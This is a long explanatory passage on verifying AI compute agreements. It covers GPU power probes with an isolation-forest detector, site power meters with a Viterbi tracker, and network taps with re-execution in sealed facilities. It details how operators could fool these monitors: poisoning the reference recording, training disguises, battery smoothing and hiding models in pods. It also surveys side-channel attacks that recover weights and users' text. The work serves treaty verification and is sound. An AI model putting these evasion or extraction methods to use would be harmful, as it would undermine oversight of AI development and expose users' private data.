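This one-class model is an *isolation forest* of 500 decision trees. Each tree picks a statistic and a cut-off at random, divides the windows into two groups, and goes on dividing the groups to isolate single windows. A window that resembles many others takes a lot of splits to isolate, while an unusual one is soon alone. The standard score for a window is

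s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number one would expect for a typical window. If a typical window takes ten splits, a window that also takes ten scores 0.5, and one that takes six scores 0.66. A higher score means that the window is less like the declared work.

Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 95% of 340 windows of declared work from a separate day stayed below. Training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71, while declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68. The ranges overlapped only in the first few seconds of each recording of the model writing answers. The threshold was close to the lowest score for hidden training, 0.658, and Kimpson estimates that it could have been as high as 0.641 with slightly different recordings.

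The monitor scores the latest five-second window once every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in total. The recordings from the day reserved for testing contained 188 usable episodes in which the chip switched from declared inference to training for between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, probably left over from the previous episode, so the median delay is for the other 141.

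The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms while the model was writing answers, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 an hour, which is far too many. The obvious remedy is to wait longer before raising an alarm, since a verifier looking for a run that takes 560,000 chip-hours doesn't need to react within three seconds.

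An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

The method suits data centres that declare only inference. If the operator also trains small, permitted models on the same chips, the reference has to include that training, and forbidden training will then probably look like declared work. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because it consists largely of inference. Kimpson did not test either case.

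### Why somebody has to watch the reference recording

Leaving a declared activity out of the reference usually causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson used only recordings of the model writing answers as the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice this at once and could correct the reference.

Other mistakes cause no alarms. In one test, the one-class model was again trained only on recordings of a chip writing answers, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included an idle chip. The model scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so to the verifier it looked the same as a working monitor on an honest operator's chip.

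An operator could cause the same missed detections on purpose by training during the reference recording. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold completely hid one of Kimpson's test runs. Adding about four minutes of training, 7% of the total, to the recordings the model learned from also hid ordinary full training.

A verifier can check for this kind of failure by testing the monitor on known training. The monitor with the complete reference flagged 100% of these training windows, and the one with the threshold of 0.786 flagged 0.17%. But passing this test is not conclusive, because after Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run every time. The test has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as a hidden run would.

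Someone therefore has to ensure, by means other than measuring the current, that the chip does only declared work while the verifier records it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a state, but they think classification could be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code, because the verifier's examples would then be labeled correctly. Such access would partly defeat the purpose of a method meant to keep the code secret. The parties might reveal less of the code by using an attested inference program or a sealed facility for the recording. Kimpson compares the problem to warhead verification, in which inspectors compare a weapon with a template and first have to establish that the template is authentic.

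The verifier would also have to repeat the recording. A reference made from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days, while the complete reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% on the test day. An operator that serves many models would need recordings of every kind of work it declares, and probably new ones whenever it changes its software.

Classifiers trained elsewhere don't remove the need for such recordings. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's data and tested them on his own traces. The one trained with examples of disguised training labelled all prompt reading as training, while the one trained without them missed an entire hidden run. Differences between the two measuring set-ups may explain part of these errors.

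Both methods have been tested only on one chip and fairly small models. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and the operator in his tests didn't adapt its disguises to the monitor. A large site would need many probes, each protected against tampering, and neither study has tried one probe on several GPUs. The H200 in these tests was a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many large clusters use GPUs mounted on a shared circuit board, which may have no separate cable for a probe.

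### What a trace can reveal about models and users

The verifier owns the probe, so the operator has to consider what else the verifier could learn from it. Researchers have for years used electrical signals to steal secrets from computers, and they now regularly target AI models. *Power side-channel* attacks use a device's power consumption, and electromagnetic attacks use the field around it. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists earlier physical attacks that recovered model types, weights and private inputs from several kinds of processor.

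The experiment closest to a verifier's probe inferred the architecture of neural networks. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a three-dollar magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. Different operations produced different patterns, and the signal dropped briefly at the end of each one. The researchers recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. They needed a similar GPU to practise on and had to know the size of the input. The signal depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers in it, so this attack couldn't extract weights or users' text.

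Software readings can also identify a model. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used fluctuations in a GPU's power and temperature to identify a language-type model's family with more than 89% accuracy, and its main design settings with 100% accuracy among the options they tested. An operator might not mind a verifier learning that it runs a published model, but the design of an unreleased model is a trade secret.

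Weights are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network on a small Nvidia board. They placed a probe directly over the chip, took 20 billion readings a second, chose the inputs themselves, and needed at least 10,000 recordings. They also picked up traces of individual weights from a gaming GPU a metre away, behind glass, but this took two million recordings and assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights. They say the long-range attack is not yet practical. They did not attempt anything close to the size of a model with 70 billion weights.

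The number of words in an answer is easier to recover. A model runs once for each token it writes, so Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens by eye in the gaming GPU's signal. They could also see the signal change with the number of texts the chip was processing at once.

Users' text has leaked too, though under favourable conditions. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran a language model with a billion weights on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a probe against the underside of the board. They could tell which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV", the model was writing with 97.2% accuracy. When the model wrote a word that wasn't among their training examples, their top 100 guesses from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens included the right one 67% of the time. They could also reconstruct the rough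 meaning of the user's prompt. But the Raspberry Pi ran at a fixed speed and handled one short request at a time, while a data-centre GPU often processes many users' requests together.

Mixture-of-experts models may expose more. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that a model's choice of sub-networks for each token nearly determines the text. They recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from a complete list of the sub-networks used. They argued, but did not demonstrate, that someone could plausibly obtain this list from power or electromagnetic signals. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how to obtain such information on a GPU, but with performance counters and the chip's memory system rather than a probe.

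None of these experiments recovered conversations from the power cable of a busy data-centre GPU, but it may be possible, because the attacks are improving quickly. For example, Horvath and colleagues usually needed a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer to extract a weight at close range, whereas an earlier attack on a GPU needed millions.

### Whether a slower signal would be enough

The verifier may not need such a detailed signal. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from 9.8 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Accuracy was lower still, at 92.1%, with 76,000 readings a second, so differences of this size may be partly chance. Nearly all of the signal's strength lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200.

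| Study | What they recovered | Position of the sensor | Readings a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Weights of one small layer | Over the chip | 20 billion |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Words and the gist of prompts | Under the processor | About 500 million |
| Kimpson | Whether work was declared | Power cable | 200,000 |
| Maia and colleagues | Network architecture | Power cable | 47,000 |
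| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or other work | Power cable | 38,000 to 9.8 million |

A limit of 38,000 readings a second would rule out the methods that recovered weights and text in these experiments, which needed thousands of times as many. It would protect the architecture much less, because Maia and colleagues used almost the same rate to infer it. To protect the architecture, the verifier would have to use a lower rate, perhaps 1,000 readings a second, which can show patterns of up to 500 cycles a second. Maia and colleagues expected that any rate below their own would make short operations hard to see, so a lower rate might hide the architecture while still revealing training, but nobody has tested this.

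Even with slower sampling, the verifier could still measure how long the answers were, at least on a chip with only one user at a time. A GPU that writes 50 tokens a second for one user produces a power rhythm of 50 cycles a second. The clearest signs of training are in the same range, so sampling fast enough to detect them could also pick up this rhythm.

A rough calculation shows that taking readings slowly enough limits how much of users' text the signal can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 contains at most about 18 bits of information. One 12-bit reading a second carries at most 12 bits, so it can't convey more than a small part of the text from a chip that writes hundreds of tokens a second, no matter how it is analyzed. At 38,000 16-bit readings a second, the signal could carry about 600,000 bits a second, which is more than enough for the text. At that rate, only the difficulty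 of the attack protects users, and the attack may become easier.

The operator also needs assurance that the probe can record only slow changes in the current. Taking fewer readings doesn't ensure this, because fast changes then appear in the recording as false slow ones, an effect called *aliasing*. Kimpson's equipment had no filter against it, and he calculates that when the chip was idle, fast signals could have contributed up to 13 times as much to the recording as the slow signals he wanted. A simple electrical filter in front of the digitiser would remove most of the fast signal before anyone could record it. The operator could inspect such a filter more easily than software, and a secret update couldn't switch it off.

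The most useful missing experiment would apply both kinds of analysis to the same recordings at many sampling rates, to find out whether any rate lets the verifier recognise training without being able to reconstruct the model. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their reduced rates only on undisguised work, so the experiment should also include disguised work. It might not need new measurements at first, since both probe studies have published their recordings.

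As with the chip's own sensors, the parties could analyse the signal inside the data centre and send out only the verdict. A device that reports one of three classes every five seconds sends at most 3.4 kilobytes a day. Even if someone had secretly built the device to steal the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, sending them would take more than 100,000 years. But 3.4 kilobytes is enough for an encryption key or a page of somebody's conversation. One yes-or-no verdict an hour would reduce the total to three bytes a day and still be frequent enough to find a large training run.

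For this to work, both sides have to trust the device. The operator will want to examine its software to be sure it sends nothing else, but an operator that has read the detection program can practise evading it, as the evaders in some of Rahman and Tajdari's tests did. Neither probe study has tested its detector against an operator that has practised this way, or built a device that both sides could inspect.

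## Detecting a training run from a data centre's power meter

A verifier that clips a probe to every GPU needs thousands of probes. A single meter on a building's supply cable would be easier to install and guard, but it would take only a few readings a second and measure only the combined power use of all the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) argues that such a meter can still reveal a large training run, because the run makes the site's total power use rise and fall regularly. The authors tested this on simulated data centres.

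### Why the chips pulse together

In a large training run, each GPU processes its share of a batch and then exchanges results with the others, so that every copy of the weights changes in the same way. This is called *synchronous* training because no GPU can begin its next step until the slowest one has finished. The GPUs draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate and wait.

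Kimpson and colleagues took their model of this cycle from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how data centres affect the electricity grid. In that model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second (hertz, or Hz). Calculation fills 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% for the rest.

The rhythm is visible from outside the data centre because the chips' power use rises and falls in sync. If 10,000 GPUs drawing 700 watts each drop by 30% at the same moment, the site's power falls by 2.1 megawatts. If they dropped at random moments, the fluctuations would mostly cancel and the site's power would vary by roughly 21 kilowatts, because the total fluctuation from independent chips grows with the square root of their number.

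Inference has no such shared timing, because separate groups of chips serve separate users and don't wait for one another. Each chip still works in steps, as in training, but requests join and leave the batch at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

### From a rhythm to a line

To look for a rhythm, the verifier calculates how strongly the readings vary at each frequency. For readings x taken at times t, with their average subtracted, the strength at frequency f is

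S(f) = (Σ x cos 2πft)² + (Σ x sin 2πft)²

If the power rises and falls f times a second, the products in one or both sums mostly have the same sign and add up to a large number. Otherwise they cancel. The *spectrum* is a plot of S against f. Synchronous training produces a narrow peak in it, called a line, while inference produces fluctuations across a broad range of frequencies.

The line would be easy to find if its frequency stayed constant, but real runs speed up and slow down. An overheating GPU or a congested network link makes every other chip wait, which can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. These changes spread the line across a range of frequencies. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a standard test for a fixed line detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 Hz.

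### Following the line as it drifts

They therefore used the *Viterbi tracker*, a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates a spectrum for each. Every frequency in a frame gets a score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the frame's median strength. A frequency at the median scores 0, and one about 20 times as strong scores 3.

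The tracker then looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score, but it subtracts one point for each step the path takes up or down in frequency. Here is a toy version with three moments and three frequencies:

| Score | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.94 Hz | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.88 Hz | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The tracker works from left to right and keeps, for each cell, the best total of any path that ends there. Take 0.94 Hz at moment 2. A path from 0.88 Hz brings 3 points and pays 1 for the step, which leaves 2. A path that was already at 0.94 Hz brings 1, and one from 1.00 Hz brings 0 and pays 1. The best of these is 2, and the cell's own score of 2 makes 4. The other cells work the same way:

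| Best total | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.94 Hz | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.88 Hz | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The highest final total is 7, and tracing it backwards gives the path 0.88, 0.94, 0.94. Picking the highest score at each moment would have given 0.88, 1.00, 0.94. The scores on that path add up to 9, but its three steps reduce the total to 6. The tracker therefore treats the score of 3 at moment 2 as a stray fluctuation.

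The real grid has 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and 36 frames allow about 10⁴⁹ paths. Because the tracker keeps only the best path to each cell, it needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons. It divides the highest total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, which 1% of simulated traces without a large training run exceeded. One trace without a large run scored 0.73, because even random fluctuations contain some path that scores above average.

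### What the tracker finds

In each simulated data centre, one large job used 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The tracker had to classify the large job as training or inference. It detected all 200 training runs, using a single five-minute window for each, when the rhythm of their power use was steady or drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. At a drift of 1.5 Hz, the largest tested, it detected 96%.

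A basic meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowers detection about as much, because a cycle that lasts one second then averages out to a constant.

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no anti-aliasing filter, because the tracker detects cycles faster than once a second from their aliases at lower frequencies, which a filter would remove. If the operator insists on a filter to protect its secrets, the meter needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of cycle frequencies.

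A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. The verifier can avoid this by combining windows. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run. If a share p of those score at least as high, the window counts as evidence of strength

e = 1 / (2√p)

A score that only 1% of the comparison windows reach gives e = 5, while a median score gives about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the e values as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with e = 5 would be enough. At an honest site e averages 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest sites set off an alarm within a day.

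### What it costs to hide

In the next tests, the operator had full knowledge of the detector and its threshold. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker found at least 95% of the runs at 43 of them. One disguise hid up to 24% of windows, but it made training take about 2.6 times as long. Another hid 55% without slowing the chips. A variant of this second disguise hid 73% and was the most effective they found.

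These last two disguises make the model learn less from each calculation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this effect by training a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens. Training with the disguise that hid 55% of windows took 267% more computation to reach the same quality as ordinary training. The disguise that hid 73% took 93% more, or 81% more with better settings. Nobody has measured the extra computation needed for a large model, which could be quite different.

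A disguised run also has to go undetected until it finishes. Over a simulated day, the combined test detected every run under the 55% disguise within six hours. Under the 73% disguise, it detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably have escaped detection however long the verifier watched, because their windows looked too much like those of an honest site.

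By the deterrence formula from the first section, cheating with an 87% chance of detection is worthwhile on average only if the gain is more than 6.7 times the loss. If the 93% figure holds for large models, the extra computation also almost doubles the chance that a random check of chip-hours lands on the run.

### Small runs and other sources of power

These results are for a run that accounts for most of its site's load. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 260 of an operator's 10,000 H100s, or 2.6% of the load. The smallest share Kimpson and colleagues tested was 20%. The tracker raised an alarm every time, but the rest of the load in that test was other training and fine-tuning, which have their own regular power patterns, so the result is weak evidence that the tracker could detect a small run alongside inference.

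Meters closer to the chips would make a training run easier to detect. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs behind 60 main switchboards, or about 1,400 GPUs each. A run on 260 chips behind the same switchboard would be 0.3% of the site's load but almost a fifth of that switchboard's. An operator could spread the run across all the switchboards, but the verifier could then look for the same faint rhythm in the power draw of each one.

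The verifier also has to meter every source of power. Data centres have batteries and generators for emergencies, and a meter on the grid connection doesn't record what they supply. In July 2024 a fault in Northern Virginia made data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switch to backup power, and they stayed off the grid for hours, according to Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

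### What an alarm can't tell

The tracker detects a rhythm in power draw, which loads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a scientific program that runs in a loop, user requests that arrive in regular pulses, and a chip's own power controller. They tested three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker alone, and each labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because two loads that draw power in the same way produce the same readings on any meter.

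Honest sites are likely to run some of these loads. For example, processing a large stack of documents overnight repeats the same steps on many chips at once. The power controller on a real A100 also produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. The verifier could list the known lines at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do, but an operator might use the list to hide training. As with the chip's own sensors, if violations are rare, most alarms would be false, so an alarm can only justify a closer look.

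An alarm also does not show how large the run is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total energy sets only a weak limit on hidden work. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, the power readings of an A100 could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. With the most favourable extra checks, including repeating the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9% of that capacity. For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, 5.9% would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over four times the draft treaty's ceiling.

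Training may produce no line if groups of chips update the weights at different times, because their power fluctuations partly cancel. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to detect, because the chips spend most of each step generating answers. In the Cantonese example from an earlier section, one step took 462 seconds, far too long for a tracker that looks for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds.

### How real data centres compare

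Ko and Zhu based the numbers in their model on published measurements of GPUs and smaller computers, because operators don't publish second-by-second power data for their largest sites. Their paper doesn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote an inference model themselves. They haven't checked it against real power traces, but they deliberately made its fluctuations large, which makes training harder to detect.

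Measurements support the contrast between training and inference. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of H100s ten times a second on up to 16 servers with four GPUs each. During training and fine-tuning, the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the chips' power draw rises and falls together. In *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) show repeated drops in power during training and irregular bursts during inference.

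The drops may be deeper than the model assumes, which would make the line stronger. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80% during communication, so the power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

There is also one sign that the rhythm remains detectable on the grid. Cheerla reports that a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, contained a data-centre cycle of about 0.40 Hz, which engineers had first mistaken for a grid fault. This frequency is within the tracker's range, but it is also within the range of the A100's power controller, so the frequency alone doesn't identify the cause.

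The length of the cycle is the weakest part of the model. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives step times of one to ten seconds for language-model training on H100s, with power swings repeating at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. A ten-second cycle has its main line at 0.1 Hz, below the tracker's range, although sharp drops in power also produce weaker lines at multiples of that frequency. The example run in the 2026 blueprint would take 47 seconds a step. A verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames, and a weeks-long run provides plenty of data, but Kimpson and colleagues tested only the higher frequencies.

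A first check on real data wouldn't be expensive, because Vercellino and colleagues have published recordings with more readings per second than the tracker needs. However, the recordings come from the chips' own sensors, and the inference tests ran on a single server. Their profiles of whole sites can't be used for this check because they are simulations in one-minute steps. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter.

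### Batteries and smoothing

Grid companies dislike these swings, so operators have reasons unrelated to treaties to remove them. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a site's fluctuations to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. A 10-megawatt swing would still be easy to measure, but an operator may smooth its load more than the rule requires. Mughees and colleagues describe a growing range of methods for controlling a site's power, including storage, server throttling and moving work elsewhere. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a completely smoothed load, so their detection rates may not apply to a site that has one.

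Energy storage could completely flatten the load the meter measures by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they calculate. In the example of 50,000 GPUs, with a one-second cycle and 70% of it spent on calculation, the storage would have to hold only about 1.6 kilowatt-hours. But it would have to absorb that energy at almost 20 megawatts and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day.

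*Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains that ordinary backup batteries last only minutes and aren't meant to smooth a training run's power draw. Dedicated storage costs extra, and *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that constant cycling wears batteries out. These costs do little to deter an operator who needs the storage anyway to get a grid connection.

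The verifier can respond by placing its meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But the power supply proposed in *EasyRider* sits inside each rack, so the verifier would need a meter in every rack, and Meta's site has about 2,300 racks of GPUs. Software that changes how much power the chips draw is harder to deal with, because the load is then smooth wherever the meter is. An agreement could require operators to switch off such software during inspections, but the grid company might object.

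### What one number for a whole site reveals

A site-level meter threatens users' privacy much less than a probe on one GPU. A meter that takes four 16-bit readings a second records at most 64 bits a second, about as much information as three or four tokens of text. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a fairly small inference site of one megawatt that received 3,400 prompts a second. No method could reconstruct those conversations from 64 bits a second.

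The operator's own plans are more exposed. The readings show when a large run starts, pauses and ends, which may help a competitor guess when a new model will appear. The rhythm of the power draw also shows how long each training step takes. If one run is spread over several campuses, their power draw rises and falls in sync, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes. An observer with several meters could therefore tell which sites are working together.

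The readings also show how busy the site is. Demand for inference rises and falls over the course of users' days. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) found in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* that this pattern is flatter at sites that fill idle chips with jobs that can wait, so total power use partly hides how much of the work is for users. Grid companies can already see much of this, but operators treat the information as commercially sensitive and might not want a rival government to have it.

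Like the other sensors, the meter could send out alarms and nothing else. Letting the operator inspect the detection program would be less risky here, because the program was tested on the assumption that the operator knew how it worked.

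## Network taps and re-execution in a sealed facility

A network tap copies the traffic between machines, which includes prompts, replies, training data and weights. It can therefore reveal much more than a power meter, which can show that thousands of chips are working in step but not what they are working on. The least intrusive way to use a tap is to measure how much data flows and when, without reading any of it.

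### What volume and rhythm can show

Machines training a model together exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of 16-bit gradients takes up 140 gigabytes, while a chatbot's 500-token reply is about two kilobytes of text.

Suppose a pod (a group of closely connected servers) has 256 chips serving users, and each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second. The replies add up to about one megabyte a second. Even if files, logs and other messages made the total a hundred times larger, a link at that rate would take 23 minutes to carry one set of gradients. A training run spread over several pods would therefore be very slow or produce far more traffic than serving users does. Encryption wouldn't hide the difference, because an observer could still see the volume and timing of the messages.

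The factor of a hundred comes from Naci Cankaya of MIRI, who uses it as an upper limit in estimating the cost of taps. He lists the real make-up of data-centre traffic as an open question.

The contrast is also clear only at the edge of a pod, because inference moves a lot of data inside the pod too when developers split large models among many chips. Training methods that exchange gradients less often would weaken the signal. Reinforcement learning is a mixed case, because the chips that generate answers need a fresh copy of the weights after each update.

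It is unclear how reliably traffic patterns alone can distinguish training from inference. Cankaya's review of earlier work cites no accuracy measurements for this approach. The review describes an AI inspector that classified chips as training or running a model, but it used readings such as power, memory use and temperature. The main proposals for taps therefore also use the contents of the traffic.

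### Following one request to a verdict

Cankaya's 2026 working draft describes a system that rival states could use with existing chips. The operator may connect a pod to the outside only through a tapped link. A device called an active warden cleans the traffic on that link so that packet headers and timing can't carry hidden messages.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a recipe. The system first fixes a record of what happened:

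1. The request enters the pod and the reply leaves over the same link. The tap sees both as part of one long stream of bytes, mixed with everyone else's traffic.
2. The tap hashes the stream in small groups of packets, without knowing where a message begins or what it contains.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same signal.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
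5. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each range of hashes contains.

The verifier holds only hashes at this point. Weeks later, it may pick the ones that cover the recipe:

1. It sends its choice through a one-way link into an air-gapped set of computers in the operator's data centre. Air-gapped means that they have no connection to the outside except a few controlled links.
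2. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights and the details needed to repeat the work, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together.
3. The computers hash the traffic and compare the result with the tap's hashes.
4. They run the declared model on the request and check that it produces the recorded reply.
5. They test whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
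6. If the computers agree, they release an answer in a fixed format to both sides. When all is well, it may consist only of the hashes the verifier asked about.

The verifier needs few such checks. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the operator misreported no more than 0.1% of all requests.

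Storing the traffic is a larger burden, because at 100 megabytes a second per pod, an operator with 10,000 chips would accumulate about 30 petabytes in 90 days. Cankaya would also let the operator recreate the traffic when challenged, but ordinary networking software divides the same message into packets differently each time. He says forthcoming research has demonstrated software that divides messages identically every time.

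### Training that never crosses the tap

Checking requests doesn't show what the chips did between them. A pod of 256 H100s running at half speed would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, without its gradients ever leaving the pod. In that time, it could train a 70-billion-weight model on 2.4 trillion tokens. This is roughly 10 terabytes of text, which could arrive at just over a megabyte a second, about the same rate as the replies in the earlier example.

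The operator would have more trouble getting the finished model out. Under the draft, recomputation should account for all or almost all the data that leave a pod, so 140 gigabytes of weights couldn't pass as recipes. The operator might instead use a physical side channel, such as radio waves or signals on the power line. Cankaya thinks holding such channels below kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, sending the weights out would take 35 years.

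But the operator could leave the model in the pod and wait for the agreement to end. Cankaya proposes two further checks that would make this harder. *Resource accounting* compares the computation the declared work required with the pod's capacity, and the operator would have to explain a large surplus. In *memory wiping*, the verifier fills a pod's memory and disks with random data, then requests pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A pod that still holds a secret model has no room for all the random data, so it must fetch some from elsewhere and will respond late.

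Wiping takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. If wiping took three hours once a week, the pod would lose 1.8% of its time. A hidden three-month run would lose its progress at each wipe unless the operator could first move the weights elsewhere. Resource accounting is less developed, and Cankaya refers to work that others have not yet published.

Declared training needs a different arrangement, because a large run spans many pods. The verifier can draw one boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it. Baker and colleagues estimate that those links carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could store only random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether optical splitters work reliably on such links. The draft's scheme is therefore better suited to checking that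 a data centre only serves users than to checking a frontier training run.

### Rival suppliers instead of one trusted chip

The sealed computers handle the operator's secrets and produce the verdict, so both sides have to rely on them. Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have maliciously changed a chip's electrical properties without adding any components, and because nothing is added, such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

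His solution is to use at least three small clusters, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers. Every cluster receives the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their outputs agree.

If a Chinese operator's workloads were checked by an American verifier, the American cluster might try to add part of a secret model to its report. That report would then differfrom the other two and would not be released. If the Chinese cluster falsely approved a forbidden workload, its result would differ from the American cluster's, and both sides would know that something was wrong. To cheat unnoticed, someone would have to make all three clusters produce the same false answer. This would be easier if the clusters shared a flaw, so they should have as little code and design in common as possible.

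Both sides still have to trust the parts that copy and direct the signals, but these parts contain no computing logic. The simplest optical splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

A second precaution lets each side use powerful GPUs that it doesn't fully trust. A small, simple processor gives the GPU the inputs of a computation but not the result the operator claimed, then compares the GPU's output with that result. The GPU can't fake a match because it doesn't receive the claimed result.

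This only works if different machines can reproduce the operator's rounding exactly. Cankaya has written software that does so for one small language model, but it is a proof of concept and he hasn't optimised it for speed. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computation as running it. One step of the frontier run in the 2026 blueprint takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so emulating that step would take about a tenth as much computation as the whole run. For training, the clusters would probably need GPUs of the operator's type and would repeat only small parts of a step.

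### Telling a fault from a violation

The MIRI draft treats three kinds of failure differently. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the recomputed reply doesn't, the operator may have lied, recorded the wrong software version or suffered a hardware fault. If the clusters produce different results, they release nothing and both sides investigate.

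Cankaya warns that an operator has little to fear from the checks if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that a verifier who treats every malfunction as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. He wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which innocent errors are common, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of error or malice. He leaves those steps for others to work out.

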